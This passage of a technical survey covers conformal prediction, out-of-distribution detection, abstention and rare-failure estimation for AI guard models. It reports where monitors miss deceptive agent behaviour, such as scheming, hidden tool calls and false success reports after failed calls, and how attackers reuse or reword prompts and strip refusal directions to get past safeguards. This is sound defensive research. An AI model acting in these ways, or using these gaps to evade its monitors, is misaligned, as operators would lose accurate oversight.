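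The coverage figures also reflect a change in both the wording of the prompts and the mix of classes, which went from all harmless in calibration to all harmful after the shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats label shift, a change in the mix of classes, separately from covariate shift and credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with the weighted method for label shift. That method could not have helped here because the calibration set had no harmful prompts to weight. A few hundred labelled harmful prompts would have allowed a separate threshold for that class, which stays valid when only the mix of classes changes.

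Leong did not report how often the system abstained. If the guard is fixed, a new threshold can raise coverage only by adding labels to some prediction sets. Some of the regained coverage probably comes from harmful prompts whose set grew from "safe" to both labels. Sending these prompts to a person is better than letting them through, but the new threshold also sends more harmless prompts for human review.

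### Clipped weights with a stricter target

Clipping makes a threshold more stable but can also make it too lenient. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, compensate by raising the coverage target:

1. Fit the density ratio by least squares, using only functions that never exceed a cap B. This differs from fitting an unlimited ratio and clipping it afterwards, because large values can't distort the fit.
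2. Estimate how much weight the cap removes, Δ = 1 − (average clipped weight), on separate source inputs.
3. Run weighted conformal prediction with a target of 1 − α + Δ, plus a small margin for estimation error.

In the earlier example of a rare group with a weight of 500, clipping at 20 reduced the average weight to 0.952. An operator who wants 90% coverage would therefore aim for at least 94.8%.

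The method suits ratios that are usually moderate but occasionally enormous. Wang and Goel give the example of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 with the ratio 1/(2√x), whose mean square is infinite. A cap of B removes Δ = 1/(4B) of the weight, which is 25% for a cap of 1 and 2.5% for a cap of 10. With a 90% target, a cap of 2 would be too low, because adding the 12.5% it removes would raise the target to 102.5%.

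If the true ratio belongs to the family of functions in step 1, coverage is at least 1 − α with high probability over the calibration data. It is also at most 1 − α + 2Δ plus a margin. In the rare-group example, this upper bound is 99.6% plus the margin, so the system may abstain far more often than it needs to. If the true ratio isn't in the family, coverage can fall below 1 − α by an amount the operator can't estimate.

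The stricter target would also have exposed the collapse in Leong's experiment. If nearly all source inputs get weights near zero, Δ is close to 1 and no threshold meets the target, so the system abstains on everything instead of applying a useless correction.

Wang and Goel tested the method on photographs of 182 animal species, with calibration and test pictures from different camera locations. With a target of 80%, ordinary split conformal prediction had too little coverage on average. Weighted prediction came close to the target with and without clipping, and the clipped version varied least between runs. The cap still has to be chosen carefully, because coverage fell well below 80% with caps of 40 and 80.

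### Abstaining where the data do not overlap

KMM-CP chooses the weights by kernel mean matching and caps each at 30. Its selective version also chooses which deployment inputs to cover. An optimiser adjusts the calibration weights and a score between 0 and 1 for each deployment input, so that the weighted calibration data match the selected inputs as closely as possible. The method then drops the inputs with low scores and recomputes the weights for the rest. The coverage claim applies only to the inputs that remain.

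Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, evaluated it on five datasets of molecular properties, using the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of each dataset as the test set. The selective version kept half of the test molecules. This table gives the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, over targets from 50% to 90%:

| Dataset | No weights | Logistic classifier | Kernel matching | Selective matching |
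|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On average, the selective version's gap was 55% smaller than that of the best density-based competitor. But part of this reduction comes from dropping the half of the molecules that were hardest to match, while the other methods had to handle all of them. On BBB-Martins, the gap was still 21 points after selection. On HIV, the logistic classifier did worse than using no weights, so a poor ratio estimate can make results worse.

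Laghuvarapu and colleagues also bound the coverage error by the sum of a term for the remaining mismatch and a term that shrinks as 1/√ESS. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 62 percentage points at an ESS of 100 and 6 points at 10,000. The bound shows why both a close match and a large ESS matter, but it is too loose to certify a guard.

### Counting the error in the weights

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, give a bound that includes the error in the estimated weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, with high probability over the calibration data,

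average loss in deployment ≤ α + Δ_w · Δ_s + Δ_shift + η.

Δ_w is the average absolute error of the weights, and Δ_s is half the range of the expected loss across inputs. Δ_shift measures how much the correct labels for given inputs have changed, and η is the sampling error. If the weights are off by 0.2 on average and the expected loss ranges from 5% to 25%, the product Δ_w × Δ_s adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points. Errors in the weights therefore matter little if the threshold works about equally well for every kind of input.

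Their method also reduces the risk from an unlucky calibration set. It multiplies the calibration weights by random factors many times, which produces a range of plausible losses for each threshold. It then picks the least cautious threshold that meets the target in 95% of these draws. If no threshold does, it abstains. In a simulation with ten calibration examples and an effective sample size of about 7, it abstained in 93% of trials.

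On a simulated shift towards harder images of clothing, with a target of at most 10% errors, the methods missed the target in these shares of trials:

| Method | Trials above the target |
|---|---|
| Bayesian method without weights | 100% |
| Ordinary weighted method | 45% |
| Lou and Luo's method | 6.5% |
| Lou and Luo's method, with cruder features for the weights | 28% |

The ordinary weighted method met its guarantee, with an average error rate of 9.9%, but that guarantee covers only the average over calibration sets. The 95% criterion is more useful to an operator who calibrates once and deploys the result.

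The last row shows a failure the method can't detect. In that version, the classifier that estimated the weights received only the image model's class probabilities, without summary statistics such as the entropy. The weights became too equal, the ESS stayed near 80% of the sample, and none of the overlap checks gave a warning. An operator also can't estimate Δ_w without knowing the true ratio, or Δ_shift without labels from deployment, so Lou and Luo recommend auditing a labelled sample.

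### Recalibrating as labels arrive

Once an operator collects labels regularly, recalibration may make weighting unnecessary. In a study of language models' tool calls, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found that frozen thresholds exceeded their violation limit more often as the measured shift grew. It recommends recalibrating when the shift nears the size at which violations would exceed the limit, since recalibrating after every small shift makes the system less useful. Separate thresholds for different roles transferred to new sets of tools better than a single threshold did, but the original guarantee did not carry over to those tools.

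Online methods update the threshold after each labelled result. For a 10% error target, a simple rule makes the threshold stricter by 0.9 units after each error and looser by 0.1 units after each success, so the changes cancel out when 10% of results are errors. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) combine an online update with weights that favour past prompts similar to the current one. They prove that the update controls the long-run error rate whatever the weights are, so meeting the target doesn't show that the weights help. In most of their tests, a rival online method matched or beat theirs.

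Online control responds slowly to rare failures. A guard can stay within its long-run limit and still miss every example of a new kind of harm until enough labelled examples arrive.

### Flagging inputs because they are unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input or exchange by how much it differs from the training data. A system can flag high scores without estimating a density ratio or using labels from deployment. Feng and colleagues tested this approach with their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

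Commercial guard models are trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. MOOD therefore includes a restricted training set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and about 534,000 general instruction-following examples. The set leaves out seven kinds of failure, which serve as tests. Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on this set, starting from pretrained language models, and built the detectors from the same data.

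Two kinds of detector helped most. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, on average per token, under a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's internal representation h from the average μ for safe training conversations,

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of those representations. This measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in its direction. A deviation of 1 counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only as 0.2 where it is 5. The distance is thus most sensitive in the directions where the training data vary least, which are the ones that PCA tends to discard.

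The system adds the detector's score to the guard's score, multiplied by a constant λ. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the unfamiliar failures had no influence on it. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. For guards based on Gemma 2 9B, these are the shares of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught (its recall):

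| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing tools or failed calls | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
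| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure alone, recall rose from 31% to 38%, or to 39% with both detectors.

The absolute gains are smallest where the guard is weakest. The second row includes false reports of success after failed function calls, and the best monitor in the table caught fewer than 3% of them. Perplexity does badly on these cases because only a few tokens in the conversation are unusual and averaging dilutes them. It works better on sycophancy, where flattering language runs through the whole response. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the guard's representations, which can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training.

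Enlarging the guard was less efficient than combining it with a detector. In tests with Qwen2.5 models, the best 1.5-billion-parameter combination of guard and detector matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than a single guard, because its members mostly made the same mistakes. More varied training data helped with some failures, including scheming and hidden tool calls, but made little difference to most others.

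Adding a detector to the guard causes more false alarms on harmless unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, while the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9% and the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The 1% limit applies only to familiar conversations. If half of harmless traffic were in Swahili, the Mahalanobis version would flag about 50% of all harmless conversations.

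Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false-alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. In the half-Swahili case, the overall false-alarm rate would fall to about 4%. But once the detector treats Swahili as familiar, it is also less likely to flag harmful Swahili conversations. The guard must then catch them, and its safety training was in English. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so its recall figures do not measure this loss. An operator who adds a new kind of harmless input to the detector's training data should therefore test the guard on harmful examples of the same kind.

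## Inputs chosen by an adversary

An engineer must fix a target distribution q before computing importance weights, but attackers choose their inputs afterwards. They can try prompts against the finished system, keep the ones that make it fail, and send only those. The distribution of their inputs therefore depends on the correction.

In the English and Swahili example, the weights correctly predict a failure rate of 10.5% when half the prompts are in Swahili. If the model always fails on one prompt, an attacker who finds that prompt and sends nothing else gets a failure rate of 100%. Recomputing the weights from last week's traffic doesn't help much, because the attacker can switch to another failure this week. As Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Perturbations*, Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the adversarial-input detectors they studied in 2017.

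### The worst case under a limited shift

A guarantee is still possible if something limits how far the attacker can shift the distribution. Let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails, and let p, without an argument, be the total probability of F under the source distribution. Suppose the attacker can make any input at most W times as likely as before, so that q(x) ≤ W · p(x). Then

q(F) = Σ_{x in F} q(x) ≤ W · Σ_{x in F} p(x) = Wp.

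A probability can't exceed 1, so the worst failure rate is min(1, Wp). The attacker reaches this rate by multiplying the probability of every input that causes a failure by W and lowering the probabilities of the other inputs so that the total stays at 1. If Wp is more than 1, the attacker can send nothing but inputs that cause failures.

| Failure rate on the source, p | W = 10 | W = 100 | W = 1,000 |
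|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

In the Swahili example, p is 1.95% and the largest weight is 10, so the bound is 19.5%. The actual rate after the shift is 10.5%, because the Swahili prompts that the model handles well also became ten times as likely.

The bound is exact when the system either always or never fails on a given input. Language models usually sample their responses, so the failure probability can lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one model always fails on one input in 1,000, and another fails on every input with probability 0.1%. Both have an average failure rate of 0.1%. With W = 1,000, an attacker can raise the first model's rate to 100% but can't raise the second's at all. But an attacker who needs only one failure can keep trying, and after 1,000 attempts on the second model, the chance of at least one failure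 is 63%.

A limit on W is plausible when the mix of languages or topics changes, but not when an attacker writes the prompts. A 50-token prompt that averages 3 nats of surprisal per token in ordinary traffic has a probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰. An attacker who sends only that prompt makes it about 10⁶⁵ times as likely.

### Training against the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to minimise its highest average loss over a set of possible target distributions, instead of its average loss on a single distribution. The set usually contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. If the distance limit is a cap of W on the density ratio, DRO minimises the average loss over the worst 1/W of the training examples, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For W = 100, these are the worst 1% of examples.

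Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that when this objective counts the errors of a classifier without randomness, the CVaR is exactly min(1, Wp), where p is the average error rate. This never falls as p rises, so no robust training method can achieve a lower worst-case error rate than the classifier with the fewest errors on average. In practice, developers train on smooth losses, which can favour different models. But the robust objective, like fixed importance weights, has little effect once a model fits every training example.

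Choosing a classifier at random is a way around the result. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five classifiers, each 90% accurate, at least four of which are right on every input. With W = 10, an attacker can raise the error rate of any one of them to 100%. If the system picks one of the five at random for each input, the attacker can raise the error rate to at most 20%.

Their training method builds such a set by boosting. In each round, it gives more weight to examples that the current classifiers get wrong, up to the cap, and trains another classifier on the weighted data. It then sets how often to use each classifier. On four benchmark datasets, this performed better on the worst-off examples than training a single deterministic model. The protection is weaker against an attacker who can resend an input, because at a 20% error rate, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the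 time.

### A patch that fails on one input in a thousand

Suppose an inference-time patch reduces a system's average failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the remaining failures are inputs on which it always fails. A test on 2,000 ordinary prompts would find about two failures, and would have a 14% chance of finding none.

An attacker who tries ordinary prompts at random needs about 1,000 attempts to find a failure, compared with 100 before the patch. The patch makes failures harder to find, but the attacker needs to find only one. After that, the prompt works every time, and anyone who learns of it can use it too.

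The overall failure rate may not reveal the attack either. If attackers send 0.1% of traffic and reuse a prompt that always works, a failure rate of 0.1% rises only to 0.2%. The operator can block the prompt after discovering it, but the other failures remain, and reworded versions of the prompt may still work.

An attacker can still exploit a system that abstains when it is unsure if the system judges each input separately. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives the best rule of this kind. The rule divides an input's likelihood among inputs the classifier gets right by its likelihood among those the classifier gets wrong, and the system abstains when this ratio is low. The paper's approximations to the rule outperformed existing ones on images and text under natural covariate shift. However, the rule is optimal only for a fixed mix of inputs, and an attacker who finds one accepted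 input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters, found a misclassified example of each, and made 3,000 copies of it with an imperceptible change to one pixel. They mixed these copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a classifier that decides whether to abstain on each input separately, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on the mixture. When capital letters replaced the altered copies, its error rate was 0.8%, because it abstained on most of the capitals.

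### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a learner can limit its errors on arbitrary inputs if it may abstain and can see all the unlabelled test inputs before deciding when to abstain. The learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from the source. An attacker who knows h, the training data and the algorithm then replaces any number of n ordinary test inputs with anything. Finally, the learner sees the resulting test set, without labels, and chooses which inputs to answer.

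Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Search for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
2. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, abstain on every input where they disagree, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, stop and use h on the remaining inputs.

The proof assumes that the correct labels come from some classifier f in the family that the algorithm searches. Since h makes no errors on the training data, f agrees with h there. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set, f would be a valid choice in step 1, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

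Suppose h wrongly labels one harmful prompt as safe, and an attacker sends 5,000 copies of it in a test set of 100,000. Then f disagrees with h on at least 5% of the test set. With ε = 1%, the algorithm can't stop until it has rejected the copies. If the attacker sends only one copy, the disagreement may be too small to trigger a rejection. The system can therefore detect the attack only by examining the inputs together. The guarantee limits the error rate for the whole test set, so 900 copies, or 0.9% of the test set, could still get through.

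Abstention is also necessary, because training data can't determine the right labels for unseen inputs, as in the example of the four coloured squares. If Rejectron's family of classifiers includes the right one for each version of that example, it abstains on the two unseen squares, where those classifiers disagree.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the system gets wrong and the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects are both at most

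ε = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine features has d = 10 and needs about 145,000 training examples, and as many test inputs, to limit both rates to 5%. With the same data, the operator could limit the error rate to 1%, but the limit on rejections would then rise to about 25%.

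No algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate in general, apart from logarithmic factors. When training and test data come from the same distribution, ordinary learning achieves a rate of about d/n. Under an arbitrary shift, halving the limit therefore takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

The formula requires impractically many labelled examples for large neural networks. If a guard model had a VC dimension of one billion, it would need about 37 trillion for a 5% limit. The guarantee also depends on some classifier in the family always being right. If the best one is wrong on 2% of inputs in both training and test data, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections are both below 5%.

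### How much the system abstains

No useful limit on abstention can hold for every test set, because the attacker might replace all of it with unfamiliar inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues instead relate the abstention rate to the size of the shift:

abstention on q ≤ abstention on p + TV(p, q).

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. In the Swahili example it is 0.45, so a system that rejects 1% of prompts from the original mix could reject up to 46% of prompts from the even mix.

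Limiting the density ratio gives a better result here. If no input is more than W times as likely as before, the rejection rate is at most W times its original value. This is the min(1, Wp) argument again, with rejections in place of failures. Since W is 10, the system rejects at most 10% of prompts from the even mix.

The limit on rejecting ordinary inputs holds whatever the attacker sends, so an attack can't make the system useless for most other people. It could still make the system useless for a small group. If the limit is 5% and a language makes up 1% of ordinary traffic, the system could reject every prompt in that language. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unequal abstention can be harmful, and that collecting more representative data is better where possible.

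Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, treat abstention as a cost instead. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses where to abstain so that the highest total cost under any of them is as low as possible. If an attacker alters some of the test inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

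average cost ≤ c · (share of inputs altered) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

The first term is the loss the system would incur if it abstained on exactly the inputs the attacker had altered. The second term shrinks at the faster d/n rate, because the algorithm minimises one combined loss on the test set instead of limiting errors and ordinary rejections separately. With c = 0.1, 5% of inputs altered, and the same nine-feature classifier and 145,000 examples, the limit is about 0.75%.

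For natural shifts, Kalai and Kanade show that the system need not abstain on everything that has become more common. For any k ≥ 1, the expected cost is at most

c · Σ max(q(x) − k · p(x), 0) + 2dk · log₂(3n) / n.

A larger k reduces the loss from abstaining but increases the loss from errors. In the Swahili example with the same numbers, the limit is 4.8% for k = 1 and 2.6% for k = 10. With ten times as many Swahili prompts as before, answering them and accepting more errors results in a smaller loss than abstaining on the excess.

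### Tolerating small shifts

Both algorithms repeatedly search for the best-fitting classifier in a family, which can take impractically long even for simple families. One later, faster approach accepts or rejects the whole test set, but early versions could reject it over a tiny shift. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, fixed this by discarding the test inputs in regions where nearly all of them are outliers. Their method also gave the first efficient algorithms for abstaining on individual inputs for several families of classifiers, including linear ones, when the training inputs follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian.

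*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer connection to the min(1, Wp) bound. Its filter repeatedly finds regions that are much more common in the test data than in the training data and rejects the inputs in them. It stops when a large set of test averages, computed with simple polynomials, are all at most R times the corresponding training averages. The error rate on the remaining inputs is then at most about R times the sum of the classifier's training error and λ, the lowest combined training and test error of any classifier in the family. If that sum is 0.2% and R is 10, the error rate is at most about 2%. By abstaining on the rejected inputs, the system enforces a limit like W without relying on the attacker to respect one.

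The assumptions about the training data are hard to avoid. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without them, rejecting individual inputs is computationally about as hard as rejecting whole test sets. Both are probably intractable even for linear classifiers. But if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set, linear classifiers can again be learned efficiently. Prompts don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so for language models this work is more useful as a design principle than as a guarantee.

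The same idea extends to agents that take many steps. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) compare an agent's policy with a small set of "validators", other policies that also fit the training demonstrations. The agent stops at the first step where any validator would act differently. If the demonstrations contain only successful function calls, some policies that fit them report a failed call honestly and others report it as a success. If a validator disagreed with the agent about what to report, the agent would stop before replying. Choosing the validators requires records of the situations an expert encounters in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions. For a fixed family of policies, longer tasks don't require more validators.

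### Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

Online conformal methods, which adjust a threshold after each labelled result, don't need the test inputs in advance. Their guarantee holds for every possible sequence, including one chosen by an attacker. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the basic method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. At step t, the system forms a prediction set with a nominal error rate α_t. It then learns whether the set contained the correct label and updates

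α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. An error makes the next set more cautious. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every label and an error is impossible, so α_t can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates over T steps then gives

|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

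With a target error rate of 10%, a starting value of 10%, and the step size of 0.005 from their experiments, the right-hand side is 181/T. The error rate could be as high as 28% over the first 1,000 inputs, but at most 11.8% over the first 10,000. An attacker can cause at most 181 errors beyond the 10% that the target allows, however many inputs there are.

That allowance is the main weakness for safety. If 5% of prompts are harmful and the guard misses them all but makes no other errors, its error rate is still below the 10% target, so the update makes the threshold less cautious. A separate threshold for harmful prompts would avoid this, but its guarantee would still average over easy and hard ones. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but turning them into statements about coverage requires an extra smoothness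 assumption.

Demanding a tighter long-run average can also make individual predictions worse. A perfectly calibrated system with a 10% error rate makes an average of 1,000 errors in 10,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must stay closer to 1,000 has to become more cautious after a run of bad luck, even if the data distribution hasn't changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses methods whose long-run error rate must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every sequence. If the data come from one fixed distribution, the total deviation from correct coverage over T steps can still grow at the best achievable rate, √T, for β up to 1/2. For larger β, it grows at least as fast as T^β. Their method uses ordinary split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the long-run limit requires it.

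All these methods need feedback, and adaptive conformal inference requires checking after every prediction whether it was wrong. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, reduce this requirement to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers a language model gives. Their method, ExAUL, picks its confidence threshold at random, with a higher probability for thresholds that have worked well. One rating provides information about many thresholds, because if users reject an answer given with a confidence of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have allowed the same mistake. Over T questions, the number of wrong answers beyond the target share of answered questions grows at most in proportion to √T, even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing all the previous results.

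User ratings are the wrong feedback for harmful requests, since someone who wanted a harmful answer will probably give it a thumbs-up. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) fits better because it guarantees coverage on adversarial sequences when each correct label is revealed only with a fixed probability. An operator could meet this condition by sending a random sample of exchanges to its own reviewers, so that attackers would not influence the labels.

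## Testing an inference-time patch before release

The better a patch works, the harder its effect is to measure, because fewer failures appear in a test of a given size. To tell whether a patch leaves one failure in 1,000 or one in a million, an operator needs either a very large test or a way to make rare failures common enough to count.

### Direct testing

A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the patched system's failure rate is below about 3/n. If the system fails with probability f on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^n, or about e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is ln 20, about 3. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Measuring the rate takes more trials, because the relative error after k failures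 is about 1/√k. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million trials.

A test without failures doesn't show that a safety measure helped. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to compare secret tokens in constant time, because the time an ordinary comparison takes can leak information. They typically saw no failures in 2,000 responses from the original model or in 2,000 from the fine-tuned one. This puts an upper bound of 0.15% on both failure rates but doesn't show which is lower. They needed a few hundred thousand responses to tell the two rates apart.

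Very low failure rates still matter when a model handles many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, produces one harmful output a day on average.

It also matters how a tester spends the trials, because both the prompt and the response vary. One response to each of three million prompts bounds the average rate over prompts, but says almost nothing about any single prompt. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They compared the single response that each model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token with 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request:

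| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Drawing from a less safe variant

Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed to estimate a failure rate by drawing them from a variant of the model that fails often. Each failure has a density ratio, which is its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the variant. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these ratios divided by the total number of responses drawn. Suppose the tested model gives a harmful response with probability 10⁻⁵, the variant does so with probability 0.1, and every harmful response has the same ratio of 10⁻⁴. Among 1,000 draws, about 100 are harmful,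 and the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁵. Its relative error is about 9%, which direct testing would need more than ten million draws to match.

In practice the ratios differ between failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the variant's failure rate, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the tested model's failures from the variant's. With r = 0.1 and 1,000 draws, the relative error is 9% if χ² is 0 and 31% if χ² is 9. So a variant that fails often is useful only if it fails in much the same ways as the tested model.

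Angell and colleagues build the variant by steering the model's internal activations:

1. Find the direction in which activations on harmful prompts differ, on average, from those on harmless ones. In safety-trained models, this direction controls refusal.
2. Remove part of it while the model writes, so that it refuses less often.
3. Bring the variant closer to the original, by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities or by switching back to the original after a few tokens. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1 and adds no variance.
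4. Use 10% of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, on 20 prompts each.

The evidence is weaker for lower probabilities. The comparison used 10,000 direct responses per request, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would produce only one failure on average. It also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no failures. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's failure probability at 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by direct sampling.

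The method also requires the model's parameters and a reliable judge. In the example above, a harmless response has a ratio of about 1/0.9, or 1.1, compared with 10⁻⁴ for a harmful one. If the judge labels one harmless response as harmful, the estimate rises by 1.1/1,000, which is 110 times the true failure rate. A person should therefore read the flagged responses with the largest weights.

Yang and colleagues train the variant instead of steering it. Training raises a signal related to the failure while penalising departures from the original model. For an agent that deletes important data without permission, the signal could be the probability of issuing any delete command. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, for events as rare as one in a billion. The events that were easiest to verify concern whether particular tokens appear. For those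 with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. For token events on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error with 128 draws per estimate averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That error is small enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but too large to certify a precise limit.

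Importance sampling suits some patches better than others. A guard model is easy to include because it doesn't change the ratios. The tester draws from the unsafe variant, runs the guard on each response, and counts only the harmful responses that get through. With best-of-16, the returned response depends on all 16 draws, so the weight is a product of 16 ratios and varies far more than a single ratio.

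### Rewording the request

Even an accurate failure probability for one prompt may be a poor guide to the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, another language model, reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a version asking how such beliefs can be "most potently spread".

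Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect if the estimates are noisy, so a direct check is useful. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to its worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

They then used the estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. If a share F of queries have a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that n new queries include at least one above τ is 1 − F^n. For example, if one query in 1,000 is above τ, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new queries include at least one. They estimated F on 30% of the rewordings, and the predictions were accurate on the rest. But the random split put rewordings of nearly every request on both sides, so the test covered new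 wordings but not new kinds of request. A better test for a patch would keep all wordings of a request on the same side of the split.

### Extrapolating between model variants

The rival method measures the failure rate in several models that lie between a safe one and a less safe one, then extends the trend. For a setting s, the in-between model's next-token probabilities satisfy

log p_s(token) = (1 − s) · log p_safe(token) + s · log p_unsafe(token) + constant.

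At s = 0 this is the safe model, at s = 1 it is the less safe one, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between them. The logarithm of the failure rate is often nearly linear in s until failures become common. If the rate is 20% at s = 0.4 and 2% at s = 0.3, extending the line to s = 0 gives 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

In a May 2026 test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, extrapolation took up to 30 times fewer responses than direct testing. The task was to separate harmful requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never complied with, which is simpler than measuring a rate. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling drew directly from a variant of the model with its refusal direction removed, without tuning the variant as Angell and colleagues do.

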